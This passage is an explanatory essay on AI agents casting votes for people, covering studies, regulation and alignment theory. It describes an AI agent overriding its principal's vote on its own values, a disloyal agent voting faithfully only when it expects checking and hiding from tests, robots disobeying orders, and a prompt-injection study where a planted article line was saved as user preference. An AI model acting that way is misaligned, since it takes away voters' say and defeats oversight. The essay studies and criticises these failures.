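A real ballot differs from these tests, which had logically certain answers. Maya's three entries don't entail a vote, but they make one more likely, and with *L* = 1 her agent is right to act on that. It would be at fault only if it treated a likely answer as certain. Hosseini and colleagues didn't measure the models' stated confidence, so we can't tell from the study how often that would happen, and newer models may do better.

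### How a note about style can decide a choice

Assistants with memory save notes about their users and use them in later conversations. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether these notes affect whether the assistant or the user makes a decision. The benchmark has 100 everyday scenarios, including 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Cahyono held each question and the facts about the user constant and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user's preferences or traits. An answer counted as deciding for the user only if two AI judges agreed that it picked an option without laying out the trade-off.

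Some of the notes came from an online news article that the user had asked the model to summarize in two lines. The article contained a line addressed to AI assistants, which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved as the user's own preference, typically for very short answers without warnings. They then applied that preference to unrelated questions.

| Model | Decided for the user after saying they prefer short, simple answers | Decided for the user after reading the planted line |
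|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

No model decided for the user in more than 3 per cent of answers when its memory held only the basic facts. The notes were about length and warnings, not insurance. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the planted line, so the problem is avoidable. But when users explicitly asked GPT-6 Luna to keep things simple, it decided for them in 30 per cent of answers.

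The test concerned advice, which the user could still reject. Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and the one human reviewer wasn't an expert in the subjects. But the same thing could easily happen to a voting agent. If Maya tells it to keep its messages short, it might stop asking her about proposals, although she never gave it permission to guess. The agent must also read documents by companies that want her vote, and any of these could contain a line planted to influence the agent.

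Cahyono reduced the problem by having models first list the essential points without seeing the notes about the user, then write a short answer. In a condition that combined anxious traits, a preference for short answers and a request for simplicity, this cut DeepSeek's rate of deciding for the user from 60 to 15 per cent and Claude Haiku's from 40 per cent to zero. A voting agent could similarly read Maya's notes on style only after working out whether it needs to ask her.

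### Should people keep some votes for themselves?

Even an agent that always predicted Maya's vote correctly might not be a good substitute for her. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, set aside accuracy and ask whether agents that vote for people would serve democracy's purposes. They identify six values that democratic procedures serve: equality, authorisation, participation, conciliation, transformation and collective intelligence.

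They think the experiment is worth running, and grant that such agents could represent people more faithfully than many politicians do and give citizens a say on more issues for very little effort. But they argue that people don't develop civic virtue by handing politics to a machine. People also change their minds when they meet opponents and see the other side of an issue, and an agent that extrapolates from an old survey gives them no chance to do so. It is also unclear whether a million agents would have the variety of knowledge that lets a large public reach good decisions. They conclude that, on first principles, AI representatives seem "a bad idea", and that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions.

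Their objection from conciliation is less convincing against a voting agent. They argue that losers can accept a majority vote because they can see how it works, but have no such reason to accept a verdict from an opaque model. If agents only fill in ballots and officials count them as usual, the losers can still check the count. But they can't check whether the ballots on the winning side express anyone's views, and that may trouble them just as much.

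The objection from participation depends on what Maya would otherwise have done. She loses something valuable if she would have read about a school bond and argued about it with her sister, but little if she would have left the item blank. Lazar and Manuali also say that their six values matter most when a decision involves the coercive power of the state, so their argument applies more strongly to a referendum than to a vote on a company's suppliers.

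In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) argues for delegation. In a large society, no one can form an opinion on every law, so citizens vote every few years and leave the rest to politicians. Lavi proposes that each citizen have an agent that reads every bill and votes according to its owner's views. The owner decides how much freedom the agent has and when to step in. This would give a say between elections to people who now have none, including those without the time or education to study legislation.

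But Lavi's proposal assumes that developers have already solved the problems of bias, error and safety. With current agents, the people delegation is meant to include often have thin records, so they gain a real say only if someone first finds out what they think.

Delegation also makes it harder to keep ballots secret. A secret ballot protects people from pressure, because a husband or an employer can't punish a vote he can't see. For Maya to check her agent's work, it must keep a log of how it voted, and someone with power over her could demand to see the log. Lavi answers worries about privacy by pointing to the security of military and financial systems and to people's willingness to share their politics online, but neither point addresses this kind of pressure. The risk of pressure is by itself a strong reason to keep agents out of general elections, but a much weaker reason to keep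 them out of company ballots.

The stakes also matter. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delegating consumer decisions to agents works best when people can state their preferences in advance, when someone can verify the result, and when a mistake would be minor or reversible. Reordering printer paper fits these conditions much better than planning a honeymoon. Many votes fit the first two poorly, because people form their views as they learn about the issue and seldom find out what would have happened under the other result. The third is harder to judge, because one wrong vote rarely changes anything, but the result of an election can be serious and hard to reverse.

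### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil strictly limits the advice AI can give before people vote. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reports that its electoral court approved rules on AI on March 2, 2026. Under the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), companies that offer AI systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even when a user asks them to. They also may not express an electoral preference or recommend a vote, directly or indirectly.

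The article covers what AI systems tell people and doesn't mention systems that cast votes. Still, an agent that can't lawfully suggest a candidate to Maya could hardly choose one for her. In terms of the rule above, the court treats *L* as so large that no value of *p* would justify a recommendation. The ban applies to elections to public office, so it wouldn't affect her pension fund.

Chatbots have largely failed to comply. For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio put about a dozen election questions to seven chatbots in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66 to about 78 per cent. Meta AI's share went from 0 to 100 per cent after Meta replaced its underlying model, while DeepSeek's fell from 73 to 36. The institute counted rankings by any criterion, so the figures don't mean that chatbots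 told users how to vote 78 per cent of the time. They are also based on only a few questions per chatbot.

In Israel, the interim head of the Central Elections Committee wants AI companies to adopt the same principle voluntarily. Writing in Mint before the October 27, 2026 election, he asked them not to recommend votes, rank parties or give compatibility scores. He argues that a recommendation involves judgments about values and trade-offs, which a seemingly impartial machine can conceal. He would still let chatbots explain policies and compare parties' positions. For a voter with little on record, such help may be more useful than a recommendation, because it helps her form the view that the agent would otherwise have to guess.

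### A friend as the fallback

Maya could also name a person. In liquid democracy, members of a group can vote on an issue themselves or pass their vote to someone else, who can pass it on. In *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, Brill, Colley and colleagues study a version in which each voter names a default delegate, who votes for them only if they don't vote themselves.

Suppose Maya votes on 20 per cent of proposals. She names her friend Jo, who votes on 60 per cent, to cast her vote when she doesn't. Jo in turn names Sam, who votes on half. If their decisions to vote are independent, Maya casts her own vote 20 per cent of the time, Jo casts it 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the time, and Sam casts it 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 16 per cent of the time. In the remaining 16 per cent of cases, none of the three votes and Maya's vote goes unused.

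Brill and colleagues place voters on a line from 0 to 1 according to their views. A voter's benefit from a delegate is her tolerance minus the distance between them, and a lost vote counts as 0. If Maya is at 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.2, a delegate at 0.6 is worth 0.1 to her, but one at 0.9 is worth −0.2, so she would rather lose her vote. This is like choosing between a guess and a blank, with distance replacing the chance of error. The model also explains why friends may sensibly name each other as delegates. A vote in such a loop is lost only when nobody in the loop turns up, though critics consider loops a flaw because the vote seems to go round in circles.

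Unlike an agent, a friend like Jo can argue with other members, change her mind and explain herself to Maya, which answers several of Lazar and Manuali's objections. But she may vote according to her own views, and she won't read every proposal.

Maya could use both the agent and Jo, but the order matters. An agent never misses a ballot, so if it came before Jo and always voted, Jo would never vote on Maya's behalf. If it came last, it would vote only in the 16 per cent of cases where Maya's vote would otherwise be lost. It could also come first but pass the vote to Jo whenever its confidence fell below Maya's threshold.

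Maya can override a default only if she notices it. Few HABERMOLT users revised what their agents had written, so the right to step in may protect her very little once the agent is running. Her consent means more if she decides beforehand how the agent should treat her silence. She might let it vote on directors when it is 90 per cent sure, have it ask her about anything related to the climate, and leave the vote to Jo if she hasn't answered by the deadline.

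## What changes when many people are represented by agents at once?

Maya's instructions can protect her own vote, but whether the company publishes its suppliers' emissions depends on everyone's votes. A fund that gives every member an agent has to consider which side the agents' mistakes favor, as well as how many they make, because agents that match more of the members' votes can still produce a worse result for the group.

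### A higher match rate and the wrong winner

Suppose the fund has 1,000 members, of whom 520 oppose the emissions proposal and 480 support it. If each agent independently has a 20 per cent chance of voting the wrong way, then on average 384 supporters' agents and 104 opponents' agents vote yes, for a total of 488. The opponents usually win, but about one time in six, the yes votes exceed 500 by chance.

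Suppose every supporter's agent votes correctly, but 20 per cent of the opponents' agents vote yes. The agents make 104 mistakes instead of about 200, but all of them favour the supporters.

| Agents' mistakes | Match rate | Yes votes | Does yes win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 480 | No |
| 20% of all agents, independently | 80% | 488 on average | About one time in six |
| 20% of opponents' agents only | 89.6% | 584 | Yes |

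With *O* opponents and *S* supporters, let *a* be the share of opponents' agents that wrongly vote yes and *b* the share of supporters' agents that wrongly vote no. Then

wrong votes = *aO* + *bS*

error in the yes count = *aO* − *bS*

The match rate depends on the total number of mistakes, while the result depends on how many more there are of one kind than the other. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) makes the same point about software that sorts items into classes, where the most accurate sorter need not give the most accurate count of each class. In a vote as close as this one, agents with a match rate of 97.9 per cent could reverse the result, because 21 mistakes in the same direction are enough.

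A larger membership makes the result more reliable only if the agents' mistakes are independent. If 10,000 members split in the same proportions and each agent errs independently 20 per cent of the time, yes wins less than one time in 700. If the mistakes all favour yes, it gets 58.4 per cent of the vote however many members there are.

This can happen even if the agents don't consistently favour one side. Depending on how the model interprets each proposal, they might vote the wrong way for 20 per cent of opponents on half the proposals and for 20 per cent of supporters on the other half. Over many proposals that split people 520 to 480, the agents' match rate would average 90 per cent and their mistakes would favour neither side by much. Yet the minority side would win half the time, compared with about 4 per cent if agents with the same match rate erred independently.

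### Do different models make different mistakes?

Agents that run on one model share its default stances, so they have a reason to err together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with agents that answered 50 forecasting questions. The errors of agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. With correlation ρ, *n* agents are worth about

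*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is 1.4 for ten agents. As *n* grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so even a million such agents would be worth only about 1.5.

Those agents all answered the same questions, whereas a voting agent answers a question about one member using that member's own record. If the records are full, the voting agents' errors should be less alike. If the records are thin, the voting agents have little to rely on except the model they share.

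A fund could spread its members over several models, which would help if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions with four possible answers, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

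This figure doesn't apply directly to a yes-or-no vote, where two agents that are both wrong about Maya always agree. A second test is closer to voting because it called for judgment. Twenty models rated how well people's résumés fitted various jobs, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with those of a human. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their differences from the human's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human, since an eccentric human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Still, if one model is wrong about a member's preferences, she can't count on a rival model to get them right.

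Members may also have no reason to prefer variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person using it and still leave people worse off overall than independent, noisier judgments would. The fund's members could face the same problem. If the fund replaced the agents that err independently with the ones that misrepresent only opponents, supporters' match rate would rise from 80 to 100 per cent and opponents' would stay at 80. No member's agent would get worse, but the majority would lose the vote.

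### Voting for people who are absent

Many members would not vote without an agent. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) points out that leaving them out can also change the result. If a random half of the 1,000 members don't vote, the fund can count only the other 500 members' votes or let agents vote for those who didn't.

| What happens to the 500 absent members' votes | Chance that yes wins, although most members oppose it |
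|---|---|
| Nobody casts them | 9% |
| Agents cast them, and each errs independently 20% of the time | 4% |
| Agents cast them, and each opponent's agent has a 20% chance of voting yes | Almost 100% |

Using agents with independent errors is better than leaving absent members unrepresented, but using agents with one-sided errors is far worse. The table's first row assumes that absent members think like those present. If most absent members are opponents, leaving them out distorts the result more than the table shows, so agents have more distortion to correct.

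*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; published in EPJ Data Science in 2026) tested the idea on a real 2023 vote in which residents of the Swiss city of Aarau decided how to spend part of its budget. Each voter divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The researchers used surveys to find voters who resembled typical abstainers because they had weak digital skills, little political engagement or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's votes and had language models vote for them, based on their survey answers. Because these people had actually voted, the researchers knew what the result should have been.

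They measured how much of the damage the agents repaired:

recovery = (*C*<sub>agents</sub> − *C*<sub>absent</sub>) / (1 − *C*<sub>absent</sub>)

Here *C* is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between a set of winning projects and the set that won when everyone voted. If leaving people out gives a similarity of 0.8 and agents raise it to 0.9, the recovery is 50 per cent. A negative recovery would mean that using agents gave a lower similarity than leaving those people out.

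Agents for likely abstainers recovered more than agents for randomly chosen voters. The advantage was largest, at up to 50 per cent, for people with little political engagement when agents represented 94 of the 126 missing voters. The effect on which projects won was modest. Agents for likely abstainers restored an average of 1.66 projects that had wrongly lost and removed one that had wrongly won.

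The agents did this even though they predicted individuals poorly. On the 33-project ballot, they matched fewer than 6 per cent of people's preferences between pairs of projects, but under two proportional voting rules, their winners were on average about 70 per cent similar to the real ones. Much of the difference comes from the voting rule. Under the usual "greedy" rule, a city funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Under the method of equal shares, which Aarau used, each voter controls an equal share of the budget, and a project's supporters pay for it from their shares.

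For example, 100 voters might have 100,000 francs to spend. Sixty of them want a park that costs 60,000 and a playground that costs 40,000, and the other forty want a cycle path that costs 40,000. The greedy rule funds the park and the playground. Equal shares gives each voter 1,000 francs, so the sixty spend all their money on the park, and the forty can pay for the cycle path.

Cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. In Aarau, 84 per cent of the winning projects stayed the same when 80 per cent of voters were missing and no agents replaced them. Getting similar winners with agents is therefore weak evidence that the agents understood anyone's preferences. Proportional rules also did better on recovery, which takes this stability into account, but only by about 7 per cent. Maya's fund lacks this stability because each proposal either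 passes or fails.

Majumdar and colleagues used older language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and a conventional neural network did slightly better. They also limit their case to people who want to take part but face some obstacle, so it doesn't cover people who abstain by choice.

### Absence over many votes

A group that votes repeatedly can try to give everyone a turn at winning. Under one such rule, each voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 more every round, and the supporters of the winning option then share a deduction equal to the number of voters. If ten of 20 voters support the winner, each of the ten gains 1 and loses 2, so their weight falls by 1 that round. Absent voters lose no weight because they don't support the winner, so someone who misses the first five rounds comes back with a weight of 6 and too much influence.

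In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 20 voters, 14 in a majority and 6 in a minority, making 50 decisions among five options. They compared full turnout, partial turnout, and partial turnout with agents that voted for absent voters after learning from their earlier ballots. They measured the longest run of decisions in which a voter got no option she approved of. They also measured how unequally influence was spread, dividing credit for each winning option equally among its supporters.

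When voters were absent, both measures generally got worse under the rules designed to share out wins. When agents voted in their place, both measures were typically close to their levels under full turnout and stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half of the decisions, which left the agents too few ballots to learn from. Under two of the four rules, agents also slightly reduced how often voters won as many decisions as their support entitled them to.

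Agents didn't help everyone under ordinary approval voting, where the option with the most supporters wins. Without agents, the minority sometimes won because enough of the majority were absent. Accurate agents voting for those absent members would prevent those wins, so giving every absent voter an agent can leave a permanent minority worse off than before.

The simulation favors the agents in two ways. First, the simulated voters scored each option by weighing its features and approved any option above a fixed threshold, which is exactly how the agents assumed voters decide. Second, when Shah and colleagues tested whether agents preserved outcomes, they counted a result as preserved if it matched either the full-turnout result or the one without the absent voters, so an agent could pass by changing nothing.

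### Unequal influence in a discussion

Some groups settle on a figure between their members' positions instead of voting yes or no. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse two people whose agents' positions are averaged to make the decision. On average, each agent reports

λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where θ is the person's real position, μ is the model's starting assumption, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person tells the agent more.

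The model's pull on a group decision mostly cancels when people are on opposite sides of its starting assumption, but not when they are on the same side. Suppose the model starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and λ is 0.5, so each agent's position is halfway between 50 and the person's own, and the decision is the average of the agents' positions. People at 80 and 30 get agents at 65 and 40, and the decision is 52.5 instead of 55. People at 80 and 70 get agents at 65 and 60, and the decision is 62.5 instead of 75.

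Telling an agent more takes effort. Chen and colleagues show that people on the same side have a reason to leave that effort to each other, while people on opposite sides compete to inform their agents. People may therefore tell their agents the least when the model's pull does the most damage. Overall, the group's decisions fit its members no better than if they took part directly, though one person can gain, as in the first example, where the person at 30 gets a decision closer to her own position.

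Agents that argue with each other add another source of inequality. Anthis and colleagues showed this with their budget discussions for simulated people. When they repeated the discussions with five of Google's Gemini models, a group's final budget was 75.0 per cent similar to the one a person preferred if her agent had taken part and 68.8 per cent similar if it hadn't, a difference of about 6 points. Instructing the agent to be as uncooperative as possible, instead of as cooperative as possible, raised the similarity by about 3 points. Having it speak last instead of first raised the similarity by nearly 2.

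These groups divided a fixed budget, so when one person gained influence, others tended to lose it. People who knew to demand a stubborn agent would have an advantage, but it would largely disappear if everyone did the same. When asked about this kind of manipulation, 80 per cent of real participants were moderately or extremely worried.

In the researchers' experiment with 746 people, most preferred taking part themselves to sending an agent or leaving the policy to a single AI. The satisfaction gap is the difference between the average ratings of direct discussion and the single AI, and the fairness gap is the same difference in ratings of how just the procedure was. The share of a gap that agents recovered is

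(agents − single AI) / (direct discussion − single AI).

On the satisfaction questionnaire, agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it, so agents recovered 68 per cent of the gap between the two. They recovered 82 per cent of the fairness gap, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically significant. Agents recovered less of the satisfaction gap on other measures, about 58 per cent when participants rated the three processes side by side and about 40 per cent when they gave ratings during the process.

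Direct discussion also meant talking with four AI agents. Participants split evenly when asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among people, though none of them had tried such a discussion in the study.

The experiment offers some evidence on Lazar and Manuali's worry that people who send agents lose the chance to change their minds. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 points after sending an agent. The difference was small, but some of the change in both cases may have occurred because people's answers ordinarily vary when they are asked again.

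### Trading votes

If agents can make deals, they can't tell from a list of yes and no answers which deals to accept. Suppose Maya, Jo and Sam vote on two proposals. Maya wants the first to pass and the second to fail, Jo wants the opposite, and Sam wants both to fail. Without a deal, both proposals lose by two votes to one. Maya and Jo could agree to support each other's proposal, and both would pass.

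| | First proposal passes | Second proposal passes | Result of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, if she cares most about the first | +8 | −2 | +6 |
| Maya, if she cares most about the second | +2 | −8 | −6 |
| Jo | −2 | +8 | +6 |
| Sam | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Maya has the same yes and no votes in the first two rows, but the deal helps her in one and hurts her in the other. An agent that could predict both votes perfectly still wouldn't know whether to accept the deal. The deal also hurts Sam, and if he cared strongly enough, it would leave the three of them worse off in total.

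The Stanford class ran into this problem in its mock legislature. Free Systems gave each agent 100 tokens for buying votes and had the agents vote on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the students most. The software enforced every deal, and students could watch but not intervene.

One student's agent abandoned the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. That can't explain every failure, because another student's agent voted against all of her preferences and gave no clear reason. Many agents also paid others that already agreed with them. This can make sense, because a binding deal stops a rival from buying that vote later, but Free Systems saw no obvious sign of such a strategy.

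The class ran the simulation once, with tokens that had no value outside it, so it can't show how often agents bargain badly. The students had trained their agents to predict votes, but few had told the agents what they would give up to win on another proposal. Students could provide part of that information by dividing 100 points among the proposals. An agent would also need to know which votes its principal would never sell.

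### When a few models cast most votes

According to Free Systems, two firms (ISS and Glass Lewis) already control more than 90 per cent of the market for advice on company ballots, and three AI systems might one day control 80 per cent of the votes themselves. A proposal's wording can sway agents, so a campaigner could study how three models respond to it instead of persuading thousands of members.

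One popular model could decide a close vote by accident. In the fund with 520 opponents, suppose a single model votes for 40 per cent of the members and misrepresents 20 per cent of the opponents among them. This adds about 42 yes votes, and the proposal passes even if every other agent votes correctly. With the same error rate, any model that serves more than about a fifth of the members could reverse the result. A company could also shift many votes on the same day by updating its model, even if no member had changed her mind.

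Research on human proxies, who each vote for many people, shows that voters can't protect themselves just by checking a proxy's record. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024) studies voters who have views on only a few of the available projects and hand their vote to a proxy who agrees with them on enough of those.

In one of their examples, three voters must choose one of four projects. All three would approve of the first if they had studied it, and only one would approve of the second. A proxy approves all four, and two voters choose him because he agrees with them on at least half of the projects they know. The third voter votes directly and approves the second project but not the first, which she hasn't studied. The second project therefore wins by three votes to two, although two of the three voters would reject it. Requiring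 more than 50 per cent agreement doesn't solve the problem, because a single proxy may then be unable to secure a good result even if he knows everyone's real preferences and wants only to satisfy them.

Free Systems recommends letting members choose among models with openly different outlooks. This could make one-sided errors less likely, but most members would probably keep the default model.

A fund can check for one-sided errors by asking a random sample of members to vote for themselves and comparing their votes with their agents' votes. In a sample of 400 from the fund where 20 per cent of opponents' agents vote yes, the comparison would show about 42 opponents whose agents voted yes and no supporters whose agents voted no. Members who reply may differ from those who don't, so the fund would have to follow up with those who don't. It shouldn't subtract the estimated error from the count,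 because nobody could say whose votes it had changed. But the sample implies about 104 mistaken yes votes among all 1,000 members, and the agents' total of 584 is only 84 above half. Because the likely error is larger than that margin, the fund should ask the members to vote themselves.

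## How does voting for someone differ from the cases alignment research usually discusses?

A sample of members' own votes can show that the fund's agents voted yes for people who oppose the emissions proposal, but it can't show why. An agent might have pursued aims of its own, misread its principal, or thought a yes vote was better for everyone. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, have developed ideas about all of these failures, but mostly for situations unlike a ballot.

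### The usual cases

In the simplest case, an assistant has one user and should do what she means, even if she words her request badly. If it brings the wrong coffee, she complains and it tries again. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator.

Developers also train general-purpose models on many people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they build a reward model from those ratings and train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that such ratings usually measure something narrow, such as how well a reply follows instructions. They don't measure what is good for the rater overall, let alone how someone who never rated anything would vote on suppliers' emissions.

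Other researchers worry about a capable system that pursues its own aims and resists correction. Such a system wouldn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because shutdown would stop it from achieving almost any goal.

Yudkowsky originally proposed extrapolated volition for humanity as a whole. A powerful AI that followed it would have to combine everyone's values into one plan. Maya's agent doesn't have to do this, because the vote count combines her choice with those of the other voters.

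Deferring to a user's mistaken beliefs is a fault in an assistant, but it can be part of a voting agent's job. Developers try to stop chatbots from agreeing with such beliefs, a habit called sycophancy. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues relate sycophancy to the choice between the delegate and trustee rules. If Maya asks whether publishing emissions figures would bankrupt small suppliers, her agent should tell her the truth, whatever she believes. But when it votes for her under the delegate rule, it has to act on her conclusion even if it thinks she is wrong.

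### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by watching her and assuming that she pursues them efficiently. In the cooperative version, known as CIRL, she can also act in ways that teach the robot. The game has five steps:

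1. Chance picks a starting situation *s* and a value of θ, which describes what the human wants.
2. The human learns θ. The robot doesn't, but both players know how likely each value was.
3. Both players observe the situation and choose their actions, *a*<sup>H</sup> and *a*<sup>R</sup>.
4. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ).
5. Each sees what the other did, the situation changes, and they return to step 3.

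The robot's goal is always to earn reward for the human. If it learns that she likes coffee in the morning, it makes her coffee and doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

In one example, the two players make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items first. The robot then works alone and makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own turn, but it leads the robot to make items worth 4.1 more to her.

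While the robot works alone, it can't learn any more about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy is then to act on its average estimate. If it thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it does what it would do if it knew θ was 1/6.

### Why an uncertain machine defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar game to analyze when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

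Suppose an AI agent is considering voting no on Maya's behalf, and there is a 69 per cent chance that this is what she wants. A vote that matches what she wants is worth 1, a vote that doesn't is worth −1, and a blank vote is worth 0.

| What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The agent votes no at once | 0.38 |
| It proposes a no, and Maya cancels only if she wants a yes | 0.69 |
| It proposes a no, and Maya approves everything unread | 0.38 |
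| It proposes a no, and Maya cancels half of all votes at random | 0.19 |

Waiting for a careful Maya gains 0.31, because she cancels the vote only when it would be wrong. In general, if the human always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting over its next best option is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] P(*U* < 0) },

which is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help her and might harm her. A robot that was certain of *U* would gain nothing.

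But uncertainty gives the agent a reason to wait only if the human's response depends on what she wants. If Maya approves every vote without reading it, the agent learns nothing from her approval, and waiting is no better than voting at once.

Whether the agent should wait for Maya's approval also depends on how often she makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. If Maya approves or cancels correctly with probability *r*, waiting is worth *r* − 0.31. That beats voting at once only if *r* is above 0.69, the probability that her agent is right.

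*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when a human's rationality is limited, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper warns against building AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty. A voting agent that treats its default stance as near-certain knowledge of Maya's preferences would have this flaw, and so would have little reason to wait for her.

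### What is missing from a binding vote

By the deadline, Maya's agent is in the same position as the robot that makes staples alone. She hasn't replied and it can't learn any more about her, so its uncertainty no longer makes it defer. It votes no whether it is 69 or 99 per cent confident that she wants a no vote, unless wrong votes do enough extra harm to make a blank vote better.

The agent also has less evidence than the robot in CIRL, where the human may act many times and has a reason to choose informative actions. Maya probably wasn't trying to teach an agent anything when she opposed the costly reporting rule. If the agent treats that choice as a lesson, it may infer too much, such as that she chose the example to show her general view of disclosure. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared reward, taking a teaching human's actions literally gives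 a better result than reading lessons into the actions of a human who isn't teaching. So if the agent doesn't know whether Maya was teaching, it is probably safer to take her past choices literally.

CIRL also assumes that θ exists and that the human knows it. But Maya may have no view on suppliers' emissions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people may be unable to rank some options. If Maya's values don't settle the question, the agent can't find an answer by watching her more.

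No later reward shows the agent its mistake, either. After the ballot, it learns whether the proposal passed, but not whether Maya wanted it to. If she never checks how it voted, it can make the same error on every similar proposal for years.

Finally, CIRL has two players with the same goal, while an election involves many voters who want different results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible extension in which the robot serves several humans with competing objectives and maximises their collective benefit. That design would be wrong for Maya's agent, because giving weight to her neighbour's wishes would give him a share of her vote as well as his own.

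### Three reasons for the same wrong vote

Suppose Maya would vote no, and consider three agents that would each vote yes for her.

The disloyal agent predicts her vote correctly but has its own aim, such as increasing sales of its developer's carbon-accounting software. The mistaken agent tries only to vote as she would, but thinks her remark about transparency covers emissions. The benevolent agent knows she would vote no. It votes yes because it believes the reports would help suppliers' workers and slow climate change, and that these benefits matter more than her opinion.

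Economists who study principals and agents have mostly worried about disloyalty, because the agents in their models are people with their own desires. CIRL is mainly about mistakes, because its robot has no desires of its own and can fail its human only because she knows something about the reward that it doesn't.

The mistaken agent lacks a fact about Maya, so it needs to ask her or start with a better assumption about people with her record. Better values wouldn't give it that fact, and neither would more obedience. It would have followed an instruction about emissions, but she never gave one, and its yes vote is consistent with everything she did say.

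The benevolent agent overrides the person whose vote it casts because it has good values. The more it cares about workers and the climate, the stronger its reason to vote against her wishes, and a longer interview with her wouldn't change its mind. It may be right about the proposal, but it is wrong to use her vote to act on its own values.

The three ballots look identical, but the agents would react differently to new information. The mistaken agent would change its vote if Maya said she opposed the proposal, and the benevolent agent would change its vote if it learned that the reports would harm the workers. The disloyal agent might vote as Maya wishes only when it expects someone to check, which makes it the hardest to catch. A fund could look for these patterns by running its agents on altered records and proposals, though an agent that recognised the test could still hide its disloyalty.

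Fulay, Zhu and colleagues found that trustee votes shifted towards default stances. This shift could reflect either misjudged interests or the models' own view of good policy, and a count of votes alone won't show which.

### Should the agent obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step but may disobey it. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. A robot with a correct model of the human can detect such orders by inferring her preferences from all her orders, and can then serve her better than a robot that always obeys. The obedient robot does equally well only if she never makes a mistake. Similarly, an agent with fifty of Maya's past votes might notice that she had misread a confusing proposal and asked for the opposite of what she wanted.

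This advantage depends on the robot's model of what the human cares about. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of those things disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant things obeyed more and still did better than a blindly obedient one. Suppose Maya's agent assumes she cares only about cost and openness, but she also cares about small suppliers. She tells it to vote against a cheap disclosure rule that would burden them. The agent can't find a reason for her instruction, decides she has made an error, and votes yes.

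Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period to catch such gaps. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models improve.

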